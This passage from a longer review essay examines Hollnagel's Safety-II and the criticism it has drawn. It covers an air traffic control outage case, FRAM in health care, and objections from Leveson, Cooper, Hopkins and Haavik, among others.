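Hollnagel, Laursen and Sørensen applied the approach to a single case in "A day when (almost) nothing happened", published in *Safety Science* in 2022. Laursen's article retells the case. On a quiet afternoon, the screens at a European air traffic control centre went black. The aircraft reappeared after a few seconds, but without the labels showing their call sign, route, destination and speed. The controllers identified the aircraft from transponder data, asked every crew for its destination and aircraft type, and made short flight plans by hand. They arranged manual handovers with neighbouring centres, kept departures from domestic airports on the ground and called in spare staff. They had a working routine within about five to eight minutes, and the technicians restored the system after about half an hour. Although it broke down twice more,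 the controllers recovered in the same way and traffic was hardly affected.

The case shows unusually clearly how work as done differs from work as imagined. The centre had a backup system for clearing the airspace if all flight data disappeared. The controllers did not use it to clear the airspace because they quickly had the situation under control, and they discussed what the rules allowed only afterwards. Laursen argues that many such events never enter the incident statistics. He thinks they deserve the most attention because they show why controllers respond well and how close the system comes to its limits.

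A detailed account of one afternoon can show how the controllers coped, but not whether they chose well. Traffic was light, and the same improvisation might have gone badly at a busy hour. To judge the decision to keep aircraft in the airspace, researchers would have to compare it with clearing the airspace at various traffic levels, perhaps in a simulator. The case is also less ordinary than Hollnagel's proposal requires, since it came to notice only because equipment failed.

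Health care has taken up Safety-II more enthusiastically than most fields. Verhagen and colleagues review the results in a critical perspective article that opens by citing Hollnagel's essay. They find that much of the applied research describes how work is actually done, often using Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM lists the functions that make up a task, such as ordering a test or preparing a drug, and traces how variation in one affects the others. Many groups have done this, but they often struggle to show that the work improved. Few researchers seem to have developed, tested and evaluated an intervention.

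One problem is that a description of work doesn't show what to change. In his book on FRAM, Hollnagel advises readers to "dampen" variability that is getting out of control. Verhagen and colleagues object that the book gives little guidance on how to do this, other than by returning to rules that constrain what people do.

Measurement is another problem. They write that it would be paradoxical to judge Safety-II by adverse events, the measure it was meant to replace. They suggest assessing whether a team has become better at learning or responding in the way teachers assess competence, through portfolios and reflection. That might measure ability, but someone would still have to show that more able teams harm fewer patients.

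Verhagen and colleagues' practical advice is more modest than the theory. Hospitals could use incident reports to choose a topic, such as medication before surgery, and then study how staff handle it on ordinary days. Doctors who meet to discuss deaths and complications could also discuss patients who faced similar risks and did well. This comparison would describe successes alongside failures, which the Frankfurt and Belgian totals do not. For repeatable tasks, Verhagen and colleagues still recommend checklists and standard procedures. They reserve more flexible approaches for less predictable work, such as caring for patients with several illnesses.

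In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) agree with Hollnagel about what to study but are less confident about what to do with the results. They complain that *Safety Science* had published over a thousand articles in five years with little effect on theory or practice. They propose making work, rather than accidents, the core object of research, and describing work before prescribing changes. This would postpone the last step of Hollnagel's proposal, supporting the adjustments people make, the step for which Verhagen and colleagues found the least evidence.

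## Objections from accident research and safety engineering

Most published criticism of Hollnagel concerns Safety-II as a programme for managers and researchers, and only a few writers have addressed the question in the 2014 essay. An objection to the programme may not weaken the essay's argument. If a hospital tried Safety-II and its patients came to as much harm as before, Hollnagel could still be right that accidents are a poor basis for studying safety.

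### Replies to the essay's question

Hale, who wrote the postscript to the special issue, returned to the dispute in two joint papers. In 2017 he and the other founders of the Delft group replied to the issue as a whole. Drawing mainly on Stoop's and de Kroes's work in transport, they defended accident investigation as a feedback loop through which people learn about the systems they run and change them. This defence holds even if an accident is a case of missing safety, because the accident can still expose a designer's wrong assumption. In 2019 Hale co-wrote the paper that called Hollnagel's switch from non-events to events little more than wordplay.

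In *What is the object of safety science?* (2019), Ge, Xu and colleagues started from the premise that a mature science has an explicit object. They sorted existing opinions about the object of safety science into ten main views and judged them by four criteria they had designed to avoid solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind exists. No view met all four, so they proposed a new object, the "hazard-target system".

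Researchers could study a source of harm together with whatever it could harm, such as a tank of chlorine and the houses around it. Both are present even when nothing goes wrong, so researchers don't have to wait for an accident or try to observe a non-event. But two plants with identical tanks and neighbours can differ greatly in safety if only one maintains its valves. To explain the difference, researchers would have to study what people do to keep the chlorine in the tank, which is close to what Hollnagel recommends.

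Blokland and Reniers (2019), in *An ontological and semantic foundation for safety and security science*, share Hollnagel's complaint that people mostly define safety by its opposite. They add that the word for this opposite is rarely used. Their 2018 Google Scholar search returned 3,450,000 results for "safety" and 8,800 for "unsafety". They propose defining safety, risk, success and failure in relation to objectives, following ISO 31000, the international risk management standard. This gives safety a positive meaning, but what counts as safe then depends on whose objectives are used. For example, a factory could meet all its objectives while poisoning a river that its managers never considered.

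Hopkins doubts that safety science needs a fixed boundary. In *Issues in safety science*, he treats the boundary as a practical matter for journal editors and reviewers, who will draw it differently as the field's membership changes.

In the 2019 opinion piece *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, Cooper mentions that both Hollnagel and Ge et al. have discussed whether safety is an object of science, but sets the question aside. Cooper writes that many people who work in safety regard the field as a store of applied scientific knowledge for preventing harm to people and property. Anyone who takes this view can judge the knowledge by whether injuries fall.

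Cooper applied that test to the injuries British employers reported between 1986 and 2018. Temporary disabilities, meaning injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days, fell by 66%. Deaths and serious injuries stayed at about 24,000 a year. Cooper concluded that three decades of safety initiatives had mainly reduced the less serious injuries.

The figures are less reliable than they look. In 2012 the regulator raised the reporting threshold from three days off work to seven, and reports of temporary disabilities dropped by 29,000 over the next year. Cooper also counted total injuries rather than injuries per worker, because the source of the employment data had changed. If the workforce grew, a constant number of serious injuries would mean each worker's risk had fallen.

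Cooper's data also bear on what researchers should study, a choice Cooper has to make even if Hollnagel's question is left to others. Heinrich's version of the accident pyramid has 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury for each major injury, and people who treat such ratios as constant expect serious and minor injuries to fall together. In Britain there were 13 deaths and serious injuries for every 100 temporary disabilities in 1986–87, and 35 in 2017–18. The new threshold accounts for some of the rise. Even so, a company that learned mainly from its many minor injuries may have missed the causes of the serious ones.

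### Whether Safety-I describes real practice

Leveson relies only on Hollnagel's books of 2014 and 2018, so her critique concerns Safety-II rather than the essay. She writes that in 40 years as a safety engineer she has not seen an industry that works the way he describes as Safety-I. Methods differ between commercial aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and defence. She also accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety with the safety of products and engineered systems, which she regards as almost entirely separate fields.

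Several of her examples are beliefs that the 2014 book attributes to engineers or to people in general.

| Belief in Hollnagel's 2014 book | Leveson's reply |
|---|---|
| Designers can foresee everything that could go wrong. | Engineers talk about "unknown unknowns". If they had foreseen and prevented everything, the risk would be zero and nobody would need to assess it. |
| People can find and eliminate the causes of all accidents. | Investigators can't always find the cause, as with Malaysia Airlines flight 370, and finding a cause doesn't mean that anyone can eliminate it. |
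| Engineers describe people's successes and failures in the same way as those of equipment. | Many designers count on human operators to notice and correct failures in hardware and software. |
| Preventing adverse outcomes competes with productivity. | Accidents are very costly, and operators who don't have to worry about causing one can concentrate on efficiency. |

Leveson calls Safety-I a straw man and complains that Hollnagel gives almost no citations for such beliefs. The lack of citations is a serious fault in a book that describes what a whole profession thinks. Her denial relies heavily on personal experience, mostly in aerospace and defence, where she says engineers use some of the most sophisticated methods. She accepts that a very few organisations with less sophisticated methods may fit Hollnagel's description.

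Hollnagel's argument depends only on the narrower claim that people define safety by the absence of harm and study accidents. Some researchers describe their own field this way. *Critical Examination of Safety Science* (2004), a Chinese article, describes the discipline as studying accidents, incidents and near misses in order to prevent accidents and control the losses. Leveson herself refers to the varied methods of different industries as "our attempts to reduce losses". Her examples show that engineers think in more varied and less naive ways than Hollnagel suggests, but not that they aim at something other than fewer losses.

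Leveson, who helped write the reports on the *Columbia* space shuttle and Deepwater Horizon accidents, treats failure as a source of knowledge. A diagram in her paper shows how operators learn from crossing the boundaries of safe behaviour. A crew that always stays well inside the limits can't find out from its successes where the limits are. In his 2014 book, Hollnagel doesn't reject learning from accidents. Leveson finds it puzzling that he spends 200 pages attacking current practices and then recommends keeping them and adding the study of what goes right.

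She also thinks Safety-II would make matters worse, because it concentrates on how operators behave. In her view, engineers have to build flexibility into the whole system. Her alternative, Safety-III, extends System Safety, an approach American aerospace and defence engineers have used since the 1950s.

Haavik and colleagues partly answer this objection by quoting two health researchers, Jeffrey Braithwaite and Jennifer Plumb, who wrote that resilience "emerges from collective not individual activities". Resilience engineers who accept this view study how a whole team works together, but that does not answer Leveson's point about design. The air traffic controllers in Laursen's case improvised well, but only with data that their equipment still supplied.

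### Whether resilience engineering is new

Hopkins published his criticism of resilience engineering in the same issue as Hollnagel's essay, so it is not a reply to the essay. He found it hard to see where resilience engineering goes beyond HRO research. Haavik notes that HRO researchers had long studied why things go right, and that resilience engineers have produced few factual arguments against the charge. He also lists, without endorsing it, the criticism that links between safety research and business give researchers an extra reason to advertise their differences.

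Hopkins is equally critical of high reliability organisation (HRO) theory, arguing that nobody can identify actual HROs on which to test or refine it. Resilience engineers have less of this problem because they can study ordinary work anywhere, without first showing that an organisation is exceptionally reliable.

Haavik and colleagues give the best answer to Hopkins. They suggest that HRO researchers study how organisations work and resilience engineers study how "work works". HRO researchers look for the features of outstanding organisations so that others can copy them, while resilience engineers look for the everyday adjustments behind both good and bad outcomes.

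Haavik and colleagues describe an HRO project in a children's intensive care unit, where leaders gave bedside nurses more authority to make decisions and developed their skills. Death rates fell during the redesign, although figures from one unit aren't enough to establish that the redesign was the reason. The unit eventually returned to its earlier practices. A resilience engineer would more likely have begun by watching how the nurses already coped when a doctor was slow to arrive. The two approaches overlap, but they lead researchers to collect different information. Even if Hopkins is right that the advice to study success is old, it could still be good advice.

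### Evidence of results

Cooper returned to the subject in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), a critique of the wider programme that groups Safety-II with two related movements, Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently, under the name "New View". New View ideas had reached regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand, but Cooper knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce injuries or other adverse events.

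Cooper calls the article a position paper. It examines claims that supporters made when promoting New View to industry, including twelve from Gantt and Green. One of the twelve is that an absence of accidents does not indicate the presence of safety. Cooper compared the claims with conventional safety research and concluded that they were untested. This method can show that supporters gave no evidence for their claims, but it provides weaker grounds for saying that no evidence exists. Showing that would take a systematic search.

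Hollnagel and Poulstrup wrote in 2012 that Safety-II is a "new perspective" rather than a new discipline or practice. Hollnagel also denies that it belongs to the New View. Cooper takes the first statement as a sign that Safety-II has no methods of its own, yet the same article describes a method, FRAM.

Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, report several uses of FRAM in health care but warn that gaps in the guidance could lead to misuse and disappointing results. Sujan, Lounsbury and Pickup (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, consider FRAM alongside SHERPA, an older method for predicting human errors. Safety-II therefore has a method, but this doesn't establish that the method prevents injuries.

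Cooper's other main objection is that resilience engineers push a system towards its limits until something fails, and then have to add the controls and bureaucracy they complain about. Cooper bases this on another researcher's statement that resilience engineering is concerned with working as close as possible to "the boundaries of failure". Hollnagel's definition of Safety-II doesn't require this, and a manager who studied the shortened instructions at Frankfurt could use the findings to give controllers more margin.

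The demand for evidence is fair when managers are deciding whether to spend money on Safety-II. Verhagen and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, also found few evaluated interventions. The demand is a weaker objection to the essay, which recommends a subject for research and doesn't promise that a particular programme will reduce injuries. Conventional safety work doesn't easily pass Cooper's test either, since his own figures for Britain show no clear fall in deaths and serious injuries.

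### What kind of thing safety is

Haavik concluded in *On the ontology of safety* that resilience engineering shares its ontology with the older schools. If so, Hollnagel has changed which cases safety researchers choose and what they record about them, but he has not given them a new kind of object to study.

Haavik also warned that concepts can lose their philosophical basis when people take them out of context and apply them uncritically. For example, a manager might respond to Safety-II by publishing a monthly count of successful deliveries. This uses Hollnagel's phrase about things that go right but ignores his interest in how drivers adjust to traffic and late loading.

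In his 2021 article, Haavik found a difference between Perrow and Hollnagel that the shared ontology had obscured. Perrow calls a system complex because of how its parts interact, while Hollnagel is more concerned with whether people can understand and describe it. Hollnagel calls a system intractable if its principles are partly unknown, its description needs many details, and it may change before anyone finishes describing it.

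Much of the work that Hollnagel wants researchers to study is intractable in this sense. A team might spend a year describing how a hospital ward handles medicines, and then find that the staff have reorganised the work. The team could study smaller tasks and repeat its observations, but its findings would go out of date sooner than measurements of how a metal cracks. Hollnagel's own account of complexity therefore implies that everyday performance is a difficult subject for science, even though it is plentiful.

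Hollnagel's view of what safety is goes back at least to 2006. Cooper reports that Hollnagel and David Woods wrote that year that safety is something a system does rather than something it has.

### Where the dispute stands

Haavik complained in 2021 that Safety-II's supporters lacked "voluntary opponents". By the time his article appeared, Leveson and Cooper had both published long critiques, and Cooper had used the label Safety-1 for a position he was willing to defend. But the two critics were not a united group. Leveson rejects the label. Cooper wrote in October 2020 that he knew of no earlier academic challenge to New View, although Leveson's paper is dated three months earlier.

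Hollnagel has moved away from the word "safety". Cooper traces the change to 2013, when Hollnagel said that Safety-II was about "working safely" because safety was an epiphenomenon. Cooper also cites page 24 of a 2014 text, apparently the last page of the essay, for the view that people should use "safety" only when discussing the causes of incidents and injuries.

Hollnagel (2026) completes the change in *From Safety to Safely*. The publisher's description repeats the essay's question about studying safety only where it is absent, and presents his solution as replacing the noun with the adverb "safely". According to the description, the book is the first to dispense with the term "safety" altogether and analyses no celebrated accidents. One of its five parts is titled "The futility of accident investigation", which suggests a stronger position than in the 2014 book, where he kept existing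 practices.

The adverb "safely" has an advantage over the noun "safety" because it has to describe an activity. Researchers who ask how a crew lands safely always have a landing to observe, while those who ask how much safety an airline has may end up counting crashes. But researchers who use the adverb still need a standard for applying it, since few controllers would say that the two aircraft in Laursen's near miss passed each other safely, although they didn't collide.

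According to the description, managing safely can generate revenue as well as prevent losses, for example in aviation and mining. Hollnagel and Leveson are closer on this point than their dispute suggests, since she argues that the best ways to prevent accidents also raise productivity.

Safety-II has been most popular in health care, but supporters there are still waiting for it to change practice. *From HRO to HRE* (2026) reports that progress on patient safety has largely stagnated. It also reports that more organisations are open to resilience engineering, but there is still a gap in implementing it.

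Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026), several of whom have worked with FRAM, judge Hollnagel's influence on the field favourably in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*. They credit him with concepts, a vocabulary, a method and communities of practitioners that helped people in health care look beyond errors and compliance. They acknowledge that the contrast with Safety-I is contested, but think it was useful as a provocation. They see his lasting contribution as a new way of framing patient safety rather than a fixed doctrine or a set of interventions. They thereby concede part of Cooper's point, because nobody can test whether a way of framing safety reduces injuries until someone turns it into a specific change in how people work.
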